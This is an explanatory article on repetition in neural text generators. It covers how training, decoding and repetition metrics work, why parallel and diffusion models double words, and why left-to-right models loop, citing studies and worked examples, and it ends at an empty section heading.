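# Why likelihood-trained text generators repeat themselves, and what blocking repetition costs

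## How text generators are trained, decoded and checked for repetition

A text generator is a computer program that produces written language, such as a translation, a summary or a story. Most are now neural networks trained on large collections of human writing to estimate the probability of each possible next word. Text generators have long tended to repeat themselves. A translation system may put the same word twice in a row, and a language model may repeat a sentence until it reaches its length limit. Researchers disagree about the causes and have built many remedies, some of which also damage good text. To follow these disagreements, readers need to know how training produces the probabilities, how a decoding procedure turns them into text, and how people count repeats.

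### Probabilities and the training loss

A generator reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, taken from a fixed vocabulary. For every position it has to fill, the network computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

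For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Many remedies for repetition lower the logits of certain tokens before the softmax.

Likelihood training adjusts the network to give the training text the highest possible probability, one token at a time. In practice it minimises a loss, which is minus the sum of the log probabilities:

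$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. Suppose the training text is "good morning", and the model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 as the first token and "morning" a probability of 0.4 after "good". With natural logarithms the loss is 2.30 + 0.92 = 3.22, which is minus the logarithm of 0.04, the probability of the whole text. If training raises the second probability to 0.8, the loss drops to 2.53. The formula has no term for repetition, and it doesn't include the model's own writing, since $x_{<t}$ always comes from the human author's text.

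Generators differ in what each prediction can depend on. A left-to-right generator (the technical word is autoregressive) predicts each token from all the tokens before it, including those it has just written itself. Almost all chatbots work this way. A parallel, or non-autoregressive, generator predicts many positions at once, without seeing its own other choices. For an output $y$ made from a source $x$, such as a translation of a sentence, the two assign these probabilities:

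$$\text{left-to-right: } \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \qquad\qquad \text{parallel: } \prod_t p(y_t \mid x)$$

The parallel design is faster because one pass through the network can fill the whole sentence, but the choice at position 5 cannot depend on the choice at position 4.

Generators that work from a source also use attention. At each output step, attention gives every source token a weight, and the weights sum to one. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over a three-word source mean the model draws mostly on the first word at that step.

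### Decoding

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it can miss a more probable text. Suppose the first token has probability 0.6 and its best successor has 0.3, which gives the pair a probability of 0.18. A first token with probability 0.4 and a successor with 0.9 would give 0.36, but greedy decoding would not choose them. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping a few of the most probable partial texts at each step and choosing among them at the end.

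Sampling instead draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the toy probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Truncation sampling discards unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so with p = 0.9 it would keep the first two toy tokens (0.91 together) and drop the third. At that setting, when one token has a probability above 0.9, top-p sampling can draw only that token, so it can't break a loop in which every repeated token is that probable.

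The choice of decoder strongly affects how much a model repeats itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. Every model looped at low temperature, and looping fell as the temperature rose. Yet developers typically run reasoning models at low temperature to keep the output stable and reproducible, according to *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026), a report by Liquid AI, which makes small language models.

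### Counting repeats

The commonest measure of repetition counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens. The score rep-n is one minus the share of distinct n-grams among all the n-grams in a text. A text of $L$ tokens has $L - n + 1$ of them, so

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{L - n + 1}$$

The sentence "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept" has nine two-word runs, of which eight are distinct because "the cat" occurs twice, so its rep-2 is 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. Its rep-3 is zero because no three-word run recurs. A sentence of five different tokens written four times in a row has 17 four-token runs, of which only five are distinct, so the rep-4 of the whole text is 1 − 5/17, or about 0.71.

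*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a study of reasoning in several languages, uses rep-4 as a proxy for looping and finds that it rises with the length of a model's reasoning. Part of that rise is unavoidable because a longer text draws on the same vocabulary.

Repetition can also be measured in single predictions, without generating any text. The researcher feeds the model human writing and checks, at each position, whether the model's most probable next token already occurs in a fixed number of preceding tokens. The share of positions where it does can then be compared with the share for the words the human author wrote.

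Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, applied both measures to a 16-layer network of their own, which they had trained for likelihood on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia. They gave it the first 50 tokens of a held-out passage and let it write 100 more. One of the prompts ended in mid-scene, with an engine failing and a crash on the way. The greedy continuation ran like this, over and over:

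> "We're going to crash. We're going to crash. We're going to crash."

That passage scored 0.787 on rep-4. Another, which ended up repeating the single word "Portuguese", scored 0.744. A less repetitive passage, a sports biography in which a player joined one honorary team after another on dates in January and February, scored 0.277.

Averaged over the validation passages, 43% of the n-grams in the greedy continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in the human text. On a separate test set, beam search, which is better than greedy decoding at finding probable text, was also more repetitive: 52% of its four-token runs were repeats, against 44% for greedy decoding and 0.6% for human text.

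The next-token measure showed a smaller gap, though arguably a more informative one. The model's top prediction had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. Because the model was given human prose, a loop in its own earlier output cannot explain the difference. On the test set, more than half of these repeated predictions were wrong.

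Those numbers are from 2019, for a research model using the two decoding methods most prone to repetition. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as relatively rare in some models tuned to follow instructions, such as ChatGPT. It still occurs, though. For *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a current open model, with its developers' recommended settings (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20) on 20 prompts covering reasoning, lists and structured output. It looped in 9 of 200 generations, or 4.5%. The older and much smaller Qwen3-4B looped in 15.6% of 500 generations.

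A loop is a span of text that a model repeats verbatim many times in succession, and the measured loop rate depends heavily on how much repetition the definition requires. Chen and Wang required a span of at least four tokens to occur five times in a row, with the repetitions covering at least 60 tokens in total. When they recounted 1,780 generations from three models, they found 309 loops with a looser rule of three repetitions covering 30 tokens, and 169 with a stricter rule of ten repetitions covering 150 tokens. Pipis and colleagues instead required a run of 30 tokens to occur at least 20 times anywhere in the response. Loop rates can therefore be compared safely only within one paper.

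The stage of training can affect how often a model loops more than the model's size does. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives loop rates for six models at low temperatures, a deliberate stress test. After the models were trained to answer as assistants, the rates ranged from 5.4% for the largest to 31.1% for the smallest. Further training, part of it aimed directly at loops, lowered all six rates to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

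### Repetition that belongs in the text

Good writing repeats itself, so a perfect score on any of these measures would be a bad result. Li and colleagues compared a Wikipedia passage on army uniforms with a machine's attempt to continue it. The human text describes one set of officers as wearing "two rows of nine buttons in groups of three" and then uses the same construction, with different numbers, for the next rank. The machine wrote "the Army was not aware of the Army's role in the conflict" and then wrote it again. Both passages reuse words and phrases, but only the human text adds information when it does so. Short sequences also recur often in human text. A set of training examples that Li and colleagues built from Wikipedia scored about 10% on rep-2, which is one reason to prefer runs of four tokens when looking for loops.

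Some tasks demand exact repetition. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), a study of one decoding-time remedy, has separate groups of test prompts for such tasks, covering song refrains, recurring names, repeated labels and passages to copy word for word. Chen and Wang asked models to copy a sentence five or eight times, or to put a four-line chorus after each of four verses. With no penalty on repetition, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 95% of attempts and Qwen3-4B in 91%. A crude remedy for repetition can destroy this useful ability.

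Automatic checks have trouble telling the two kinds of repetition apart. *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (van Strien, 2026) looked at 26 models that transcribe scanned book pages, and 19 of them got stuck on at least one of 2,165 pages. One model, given a blank page from an 1881 entomology journal, wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times. A simple detector compresses the end of the output, since repetitive text compresses well. It caught 736 of 749 looped pages and wrongly flagged 51 of about 40,000 normal ones. Van Strien read 12 of the false alarms from a second collection, and 11 were tables with padding or empty cells. Rows of dots in a printed index also set off the detector.

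Rep-4 can also miss repetition. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked a small model in Google's Gemma 4 family to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right, and every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans". If each line number counts as one token and the punctuation around it as two more, every run of four tokens in those 41 lines includes a line number, so none repeats and rep-4 would be zero.

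### ROUGE and human ratings

A remedy should remove only bad repetition, so its output also needs to be checked for quality. For summaries, the usual automatic measure is ROUGE, which Lin (2004) introduced. It compares a machine's summary with one or more summaries written by people. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

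Suppose the human reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine writes "on the mat the cat sat". All six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 1.0. Four of the reference's five pairs of adjacent words appear in the machine's text, so ROUGE-2 is 0.8. The longest sequence of words they share is three of the six, so ROUGE-L is 0.5. These scores are recall, the share of the reference that the machine's text matches. Papers also report precision, the share of the machine's text that matches the reference, and F1, which combines the two. A repeated word counts as a match only as many times as it appears in the reference.

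ROUGE doesn't measure meaning, so a summary that states the same facts in different words scores badly. Researchers therefore also ask people to rate summaries, typically on a short numerical scale, for fluency (how well the text reads) and relevance (how well it captures what matters in the source). A summary can do well on one and badly on the other. Open-ended writing has no source, so researchers often use a simpler comparison. Welleck and colleagues, for example, showed raters two continuations of the same opening and asked which was more natural.

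## Repeating a word because its position is uncertain

A parallel generator can write the same word twice in a row even if its training text never does. Suppose the training data consist of five equally common two-word instructions: "leave quietly", "leave quickly", "quietly leave", "quickly leave" and "go home". "Leave" comes first in two of them and second in two others. A model that fills both positions at once minimizes its training loss by giving "leave" a probability of 0.4 in each position and every other word at most 0.2. If the decoder takes the most probable word at each position, it writes "leave leave".

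### How likelihood training produces the hedge

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the average loss of a parallel generator, $q(y) = \prod_t q_t(y_t)$, splits up by position (the formulas here omit the source sentence):

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) \;=\; \sum_t \Big[-\sum_v p_t(v)\log q_t(v)\Big] \;=\; \sum_t \Big[H(p_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\Big]$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of training texts equal to $y$, and the marginal probability $p_t(v)$ is the share with the word $v$ at position $t$. The entropy $H(p_t)$ measures how varied the words at that position are, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between the model's predictions and the marginal. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the marginal at every position. No term in the sum compares words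 at different positions.

For the five instructions, the best parallel model gives each pair of words the probability below. Pairs that occur in the data are in bold.

| First word | then "leave" (0.4) | then "quietly" (0.2) | then "quickly" (0.2) | then "home" (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "leave" (0.4) | 0.16 | **0.08** | **0.08** | 0.08 |
| "quietly" (0.2) | **0.08** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| "quickly" (0.2) | **0.08** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
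| "go" (0.2) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | **0.04** |

The five real texts have a total probability of 0.36, and the other 0.64 goes to eleven pairs that no one wrote. The most probable pair is "leave leave", which is twice as probable as "leave quietly". Sampling from these probabilities, instead of taking the top word at each position, would still repeat a word 24% of the time.

Further training would not fix this, because a model that writes better can have a higher loss. Suppose a model mostly puts "leave" first, giving it a probability of 0.7 in that position and giving "quietly", "quickly" and "go" 0.1 each. In the second position, it gives "quietly" and "quickly" 0.35 each, "home" 0.2 and "leave" 0.1. Its most likely words form a sensible instruction, but its average loss is 3.19 (in natural logarithms), compared with 2.66 for the model in the table. Most of the difference comes from the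 training texts that end in "leave".

The repetition comes from uncertainty about where a word goes, since uncertainty about which word to use is harmless by itself. If the data contained only "leave quietly" and "leave quickly", the model would split its probability between the two adverbs just as before. But "leave" would have a probability of 1 in the first position and 0 in the second, so the model could not repeat it.

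Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *D-Loop*, worked out how far the best parallel model overstates the probability of a doubled word $v$ at positions $t$ and $t+1$:

$$\text{excess} = p_t(v)\,\big[\,p_{t+1}(v) - p(y_{t+1}=v \mid y_t=v)\,\big]$$

The first quantity in the brackets is how often $v$ appears at position $t+1$ overall, and the second is how often it appears there when $v$ is also at position $t$. For "leave" the excess is 0.4 × (0.4 − 0) = 0.16. Few words follow themselves in normal prose, so the excess is usually positive. It is negative for a word that follows itself more often than its overall frequency suggests, as "very" might in a collection of excited reviews, and the parallel model would then double the word too rarely.

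Translation researchers call this the multimodality problem because the probability distribution has several separate peaks, or modes, each corresponding to an acceptable translation. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example. "Thank you." can be translated into German as "Danke.", "Danke schön." or "Vielen Dank." A model that chooses each word independently cannot allow the last two without also allowing "Danke Dank." and "Vielen schön." The paper compares such a model to a panel of translators who each supply one word without hearing their colleagues' choices.

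A model that mixes two translations can drop a word as well as repeat one. *Learning to Recover from Multi-Modality Errors for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Ran, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a German sentence that can be translated with either "there are lots of farmers" or "there are a lot of farmers". "Of" is the fourth word in the first version and the fifth in the second. A parallel model that takes its fourth word from the first version and its fifth from the second writes "lots of of farmers". If it switches the other way, it writes "a lot farmers", an error that a count of repeated words misses.

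### What a left-to-right generator does with the same data

An exact left-to-right model of the five instructions also gives "leave" a probability of 0.4 as the first word. After "leave", however, it gives "quietly" and "quickly" 0.5 each and a second "leave" zero, because no training text continues that way. Each instruction gets its correct probability of 0.2, and the average loss is 1.61. The parallel model's loss is 1.05 higher because it predicts the words independently, and this gap measures how much knowing one word helps predict the other.

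Uncertainty about a word's position can therefore double the word only if the predictions are independent or if the decoder makes poor use of its own output. The second possibility is an inference for left-to-right generators, because published experiments do not seem to have tested it on them. Arithmetic suggests that the fault would have to be severe for greedy decoding to repeat a word. Suppose an imperfect left-to-right model predicts the second word by blending the correct continuation with the overall word frequencies for that position, and gives those frequencies a weight $w$. After "leave", it gives a second "leave" a probability of $0.4w$ and "quietly" a probability of $0.5 - 0.3w$. Greedy decoding writes "leave leave" only when $w$ is above about 0.71, so the word just written would have to count for less than a third of the prediction. At $w = 0.1$, sampling would still repeat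 "leave" 4% of the time. Left-to-right generators do repeat themselves, but they typically copy whole phrases and sentences, which needs a different explanation.

### Doubled words in machine translation

Most of the evidence on hedging comes from machine translation. In *Mask-Predict*, Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained a model to fill in hidden words of a translation, given the source sentence and the words still visible. Their decoder starts with every position hidden and fills them all in one pass. It then hides the words with the lowest probabilities and predicts them again while the others stay visible. With ten passes in total, it hides 90% of the words after the first pass, 80% after the second, and so on.

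In its first pass, the decoder translated a German sentence about the withdrawal of French troops as "The departure of the French combat completed completed on 20 November." For the second pass, it kept only "The", "20", "November" and the full stop. Given those tokens, the model produced a grammatical sentence with a single "completed".

The table gives the share of repeated tokens and the BLEU score by number of passes. BLEU, the usual automatic score for translations, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many of the machine's n-grams of up to four words also occur in a human reference.

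| Passes | English–German: repeated tokens | English–German: BLEU | English–Romanian: repeated tokens | English–Romanian: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.72% | 18.05 | 9.34% | 27.32 |
| 2 | 5.40% | 22.91 | 2.82% | 31.08 |
| 3 | 2.03% | 24.99 | 1.26% | 32.19 |
| 4 | 1.07% | 25.94 | 0.87% | 32.53 |
| 5 | 0.72% | 26.30 | 0.61% | 32.62 |

Repetition drops most at the second pass, when the model can first use some of the words it has already predicted, as the independence account predicts. BLEU rises at the same time, but the extra passes also correct other mistakes, so the drop in repetition can't explain the whole gain.

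Ghazvininejad, Karpukhin and colleagues (2020), in *Aligned Cross Entropy for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, measured how much probability a one-pass model gave each word it wrote at other positions in the translation. In translations shorter than ten tokens, the probability dropped steeply on either side of the chosen position. In translations longer than 30 tokens, the word's probability at the two neighbouring positions averaged about 0.14, almost a third of its probability at the chosen position. They attributed this to ordinary training, which encourages predictions to "hedge their bets" in case they are out of line with the reference. Length should make this worse, since one extra word early in a sentence shifts everything after it. The model's BLEU did fall with length, from 21.69 on English–German sentences of 10 to 19 tokens to 11.62 on those of 50 or more.

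Real translations differ in both vocabulary and word order, so these measurements cannot separate the two effects. Sun and Yang (2020), in *An EM Approach to Non-autoregressive Conditional Sequence Generation*, separated them using an invented language. Their models had to write each digit from 1 to 5 as many times as its value, so that 2143 became 2214444333. After two million training examples, a left-to-right model got 99.9% of whole sequences right and a parallel model got 95.7%. Sun and Yang then added four zeros to every target, split at random between the beginning and the end. The digits in between were as predictable as before, but the block could start at any of five positions. The left-to-right model still scored 99.8%, which presumably counts any legal split of the zeros as correct. The parallel model scored 0.00%. The test did not count doubled digits, but it shows that uncertainty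 about position alone can make a parallel generator fail.

### Changing the training data or the loss

A parallel model spreads its probability over fewer words at each position when the training data contain fewer alternative translations. For this reason, researchers usually train parallel models on distilled data, in which the translations of a left-to-right "teacher" model replace the human ones. A human translator may render "Thank you." in three ways, while a teacher that decodes greedily produces the same translation every time. If the teacher always produced "leave quietly" in the earlier example, each position would have one word with a probability of 1.

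Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ngram-OAXE*, measured how distillation affects repetition in a one-pass English–German translation model of the Mask-Predict type. Repeats made up 31.11% of the tokens it wrote after training on human translations and 12.10% after training on distilled data, still far above the 0.04% in human text. Distillation also improves BLEU. In Ghazvininejad and colleagues' experiments with Mask-Predict, it raised the English–German score from 10.64 to 18.05 with one pass and from 24.61 to 27.03 with ten. The gain was smaller with ten passes because the model could by then settle on one translation by itself.

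Distillation leaves so much repetition because the teacher gives each sentence a single translation but doesn't always order similar sentences the same way. It may put a time phrase first in one translation and last in a very similar one, and a parallel network of limited size learns from both. The zeros test had the same structure. Each source sequence had only one target, so a big enough network could in principle have learned every answer, but the parallel model failed completely.

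Sun and Yang responded by retraining the teacher to favour translations to which the parallel model already assigned high probability. After three rounds, the parallel model's BLEU rose from 19.55 to 23.27, while the teacher's fell from 27.84 to 26.78. Simpler targets are easier to learn partly because they are worse translations, as Gu and colleagues had noted about distilled data in general.

Gu and colleagues also tried to settle positions in advance. Their model first predicted how many output tokens each source token should produce, then filled in the words. This narrows the choices but can still leave more than one. For example, "Danke schön." and "Vielen Dank." both fit a prediction of two tokens for "Thank", none for "you" and one for the full stop.

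Another approach is to change the loss so that it barely penalizes a word in slightly the wrong place. Suppose the reference is "it tastes pretty good though" and the model's top predictions are "but it tastes delicious so". The ordinary loss is high at the first three positions, although "it" and "tastes" are only one place late. Aligned cross-entropy, introduced by Ghazvininejad and colleagues in 2020, first finds the best match between predictions and reference words, keeping both in order. It can skip a prediction by treating it as a blank, or skip a reference word for an extra penalty. The loss then penalizes the extra "but" and the missing "pretty".

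Under this loss a model gains little by spreading "tastes" over two positions, because either position is acceptable. The probability at neighbouring positions became negligible, and repeated tokens fell from 16.72% to 1.41% in English–German and from 12.31% to 1.03% in German–English. This is good evidence that hedging between positions causes the repetition, since changing the loss reduced both while the network and training data stayed the same. The blank may also have reduced repetition, because a model that can leave a spare position empty does not need to fill it with a copy.

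Aligned cross-entropy keeps words in order, so it cannot treat "leave quietly" and "quietly leave" as the same answer. Order-agnostic cross-entropy can, because it compares the predictions with every possible ordering of the reference and uses the one with the lowest loss. For the five instructions, this reverses the ranking of the two models described earlier. The hedging model's loss stays at 2.66, but the loss of the model that mostly puts "leave" first drops from 3.19 to 1.91, because "quietly leave" now counts as "leave quietly". Training therefore moves towards the second model, which writes sensible instructions.

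In tests by Du and colleagues, the order-agnostic loss cut repeated tokens from 31.11% to 3.14% on human translations and from 12.10% to 1.56% on distilled ones. But it penalizes "afternoon this" no more than "this afternoon", so Du and colleagues developed a version that lets phrases change order while fixing the order of words within them. Repetition fell a little further, to 2.99% and 0.98%.

*Rephrasing the Reference for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to the reference, training a small additional network to rewrite each reference in the word order of the model's output. If the reference is "I ate pizza this morning" and the model writes "this morning I ate apple", the new target is "this morning I ate pizza", and only "apple" counts as a mistake. This raised the BLEU of a basic one-pass model on English–German from 20.42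 to 25.33. In combination with other training methods it reached 27.81, slightly above the 27.54 of the left-to-right teacher, at 14.7 times the speed. By then, one-pass translation had largely overcome the multimodality problem on these benchmarks, though with the help of distilled data.

### Correcting or deleting doubled words

Mask-Predict uses iterative refinement, which leaves the model's hedging in place but lets each new pass condition on words already predicted. Once "leave" is in place at the first position, the correct probabilities for the second are 0.5 for "quietly", 0.5 for "quickly" and zero for "leave", as in a left-to-right model. The extra passes take time. Mask-Predict could translate about three times as fast as a left-to-right model at a loss of two BLEU points, and each added pass reduced its speed advantage.

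Ran and colleagues compromised between the two designs. Their model divides a translation into segments and writes all of them at once, each from left to right, conditioning each new word on the words already written in every segment. It can also end a segment with a special token that marks the segment for deletion, which they trained it to do by inserting duplicated segments into the training text. With ten segments, it ran more than four times as fast as a left-to-right model, and its BLEU score was less than 5% lower.

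The simplest remedy is to delete doubled words after decoding, so that "completed completed" becomes "completed". This shortens the sentence, and in the running example it turns "leave leave" into just "leave". Sun and Yang instead searched for the most probable text of the original length in which no two adjacent tokens are equal. The search is fast because a token's two neighbours can rule out at most two choices, so it needs to consider only the three most probable tokens at each position. On English–German translation, this gave a BLEU score of 24.54, compared with 23.67 for deletion. Forbidding equal neighbours also blocks legitimate doubles such as "very very good", for which Sun and Yang suggested a special joining token.

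Neither method stops the model from mixing translations. Once "leave leave" is excluded from the table of word pairs, six pairs tie for first place, including "leave home" and "go leave", which never appear in the data. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in real output, where text from the basic one-pass model was still far from fluent after they removed repeated tokens. They then measured perplexity, which is high when a separate language model assigns a text low probability. Even with training on distilled data, the basic model's perplexity was 1,435, compared with 91 for human text and 126 for the model trained with their phrase-based loss.

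### Diffusion language models

Since 2025 the same questions have come up again with diffusion language models, which are general-purpose text generators that also fill positions in parallel. The most common kind starts with every token hidden. At each step it predicts all the hidden tokens and reveals those with the highest probabilities. *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (2025) traces the method to Mask-Predict. The appeal of these models is their speed, which can reach thousands of tokens per second according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026).

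The mathematics of parallel translation also applies to these models. Training matches each hidden token's marginal probability given the visible text, and the decoder chooses the tokens it reveals in the same step independently of one another. *Self-Decomposing Diffusion for Code Generation* (2026) measures the resulting error as the sum of the tokens' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. For the five instructions, this is the gap of 1.05 between the parallel and the left-to-right model. The error is zero only if the tokens revealed together are independent given the visible text. If hedging causes repetition in diffusion models, they should double words most when they reveal many related tokens at once, and least when they reveal a few at a time with the earlier ones visible.

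Chen and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which a diffusion model fills a whole block in one step. They worked on speculative decoding, where a small, fast model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them, keeping only those before the first mistake. DFlash, an existing drafting model, often doubled words, as in "how many laps laps Beth". Its rate of adjacent repeats was 17.4% on school mathematics problems, 29.4% on programming tasks and 42.6% on open-ended conversation. This order fits the hedging account, because freer text leaves more doubt about where each word belongs.

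Chen and colleagues then trained a drafting model to work in two steps, using the same network for both. It drafts the whole block, keeps the opening words up to where its confidence drops, and predicts the rest again given those words. The second step cut adjacent repeats from 19.4% to 5.1% on mathematics, from 28.8% to 4.9% on programming and from 44.5% to 9.0% on conversation. Readers never see these repeats because the large model rejects them, but every rejected draft wastes time.

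The repetition almost vanishes when the decoder takes more steps. In *CoTA++*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had diffusion models that accept images write captions of up to 128 tokens for 500 photographs. At most 0.6% of the captions contained a token twice in a row. The models still revealed tokens in parallel, so parallel prediction causes little repetition when the decoder keeps only the most certain tokens at each step and recomputes the rest.

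The repetition came back when the researchers turned on caching, which is almost always used in practice because recomputing every position at every step is slow. A cache stores the network's internal results for each token and reuses them in later steps. These results stay correct in a left-to-right model, where later words do not affect earlier ones, but they go out of date in a diffusion model, where each newly revealed token can change the results for all the others. With a common caching method, 96.8% of the 128-token captions from one model, LLaDA-V, contained a doubled token.

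The effect depended strongly on how often the decoder refreshed its cached results for the caption. Repeats appeared in 0.6% of captions when it refreshed these results at every step, and in 96.8% when it refreshed them in full only every seven steps. How often it refreshed the results for the prompt and the image hardly mattered. Most of the repeats were at positions that the decoder had filled using outdated information about their surroundings. *Context Tokens Are Anchors* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, found a similar difference in captions of up to 512 tokens: 6.9% had repeats without a cache and 82.3% with one.

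This comes closest to demonstrating that a model can double words when it uses its own output poorly. A position with outdated information about its neighbours is almost as isolated as a position in a one-pass model. The link to hedging is still an inference, because Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the doubled words had high probability at several positions beforehand. They describe the failure inside the network, where attention scatters away from nearby words, stored results are outdated, and predictions remain uncertain in the late layers. They also mention a study in which diffusion models without a cache repeated themselves when run with far fewer steps. The independence account predicts that result too, but the study's explanation was a drift in what the network predicts for hidden positions.

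Mask-Predict could hide a doubled word again and replace it, but many current diffusion models never revise a token after revealing it, so an early mistake influences every later choice. According to *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026), LLaDA-8B and Dream work this way, while other models add a correction stage. One of these, RemeDi, ranks the tokens in a block by the model's confidence, keeps the highest-ranked and hides the rest for another attempt, much as Mask-Predict did in 2019.

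Some diffusion models repeat themselves for a reason unrelated to hedging. Continuous diffusion models gradually remove noise from lists of numbers that stand for words, instead of revealing hidden tokens. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces their repetition to self-conditioning, in which each step takes the previous step's estimate of the text as an input. Hedging, by contrast, comes from having too little information about the model's earlier estimates. Estimating the direction in which self-conditioning pushes repetitive texts, and subtracting it, lowered the average repetition of four-token runs from 7.28% to 4.48%. A standard quality check, which scores a text by the probability that another language model gives it, had hidden the problem by rating the repetitive texts as better.

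## Why left-to-right models start to repeat

Left-to-right generators repeat whole sentences, which uncertainty about where a word belongs doesn't explain. Since 2019, researchers have blamed the decoder, the training loss, the statistics of language, repetition in the training text, and errors in what models learn. Most tested their explanation by changing the suspected cause and checking whether repetition fell. Such tests can mislead because a change can suppress repetition without removing its cause.

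### Searching for the most probable text

Repetitive text may be the most probable text under a trained model. If so, any decoder that searches for high probability will find it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 762 million parameters. The researchers used each of several decoders to generate 5,000 continuations of web pages, each up to 200 tokens long, and counted those that ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

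| Text | Perplexity | Share ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling without truncation | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Holtzman and colleagues found that greedy decoding and beam search produced text that the model could predict almost perfectly, and much of it looped. Beam search looped less than greedy decoding, largely because wider beams end the text sooner. Sampling without truncation repeated itself even less than human writers do, but the result was often incoherent because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens at each step had enough combined probability to throw the text off course. They introduced top-p sampling, which discards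 those tokens.

Beam search examines only a few partial texts, but a more thorough search would move further from human writing, because models give repetitive text a much higher probability than human text. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) measured the average log probability per token on Wikipedia data and found −0.79 for repetitive text, −3.20 for human text and −2.93 for sampled text, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.45, 0.04 and 0.05. Over 100 tokens, the gap between repetitive and human text adds up to 241, which makes the repetitive passage about 10¹⁰⁵ times as probable.

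The most probable outcome can be unusual even if the model is perfect. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But 100 heads almost never happens, because about 10²⁸ sequences have 60 heads. Greedy decoding from a perfect model of this coin would write "heads" forever. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that language is similar, since people avoid stating the obvious and keep choosing less predictable, more informative words.

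Even a perfect model might rank a repeated sentence first. For example, a story might have a 1% chance of repeating its last sentence and a 99% chance of continuing with one of 198 equally likely new sentences. Each new sentence would then have a probability of only 0.5%, so a decoder that picked the most probable sentence would choose the repeat. This fits Holtzman and colleagues' observation that repetition is less of a problem in translation and summarization, where the source text leaves fewer ways to continue.

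The coin example does not explain all of the repetition. People rarely write a sentence ten times in a row, so a model that matched human writing should give such a passage a very low probability, but these models gave repeated tokens a probability of nearly one half, partly because a model's confidence grows once a loop has started. Repetition also depends on the model. Using greedy decoding for both, Li, Holtzman and colleagues found that 71% of four-token runs were repeats in text from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and 40% in text from the much larger GPT-3 Davinci.

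Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models would stop repeating themselves if developers kept training them to predict one word at a time. Later results partly support them. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li and colleagues found that repetition in the 2022 OPT models fell steeply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily. In the newer Gemma 4 family, Lazaridis and colleagues found that tight loops, in which a model writes one short phrase until it runs out of tokens, were most visible in the versions with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

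### The training loss

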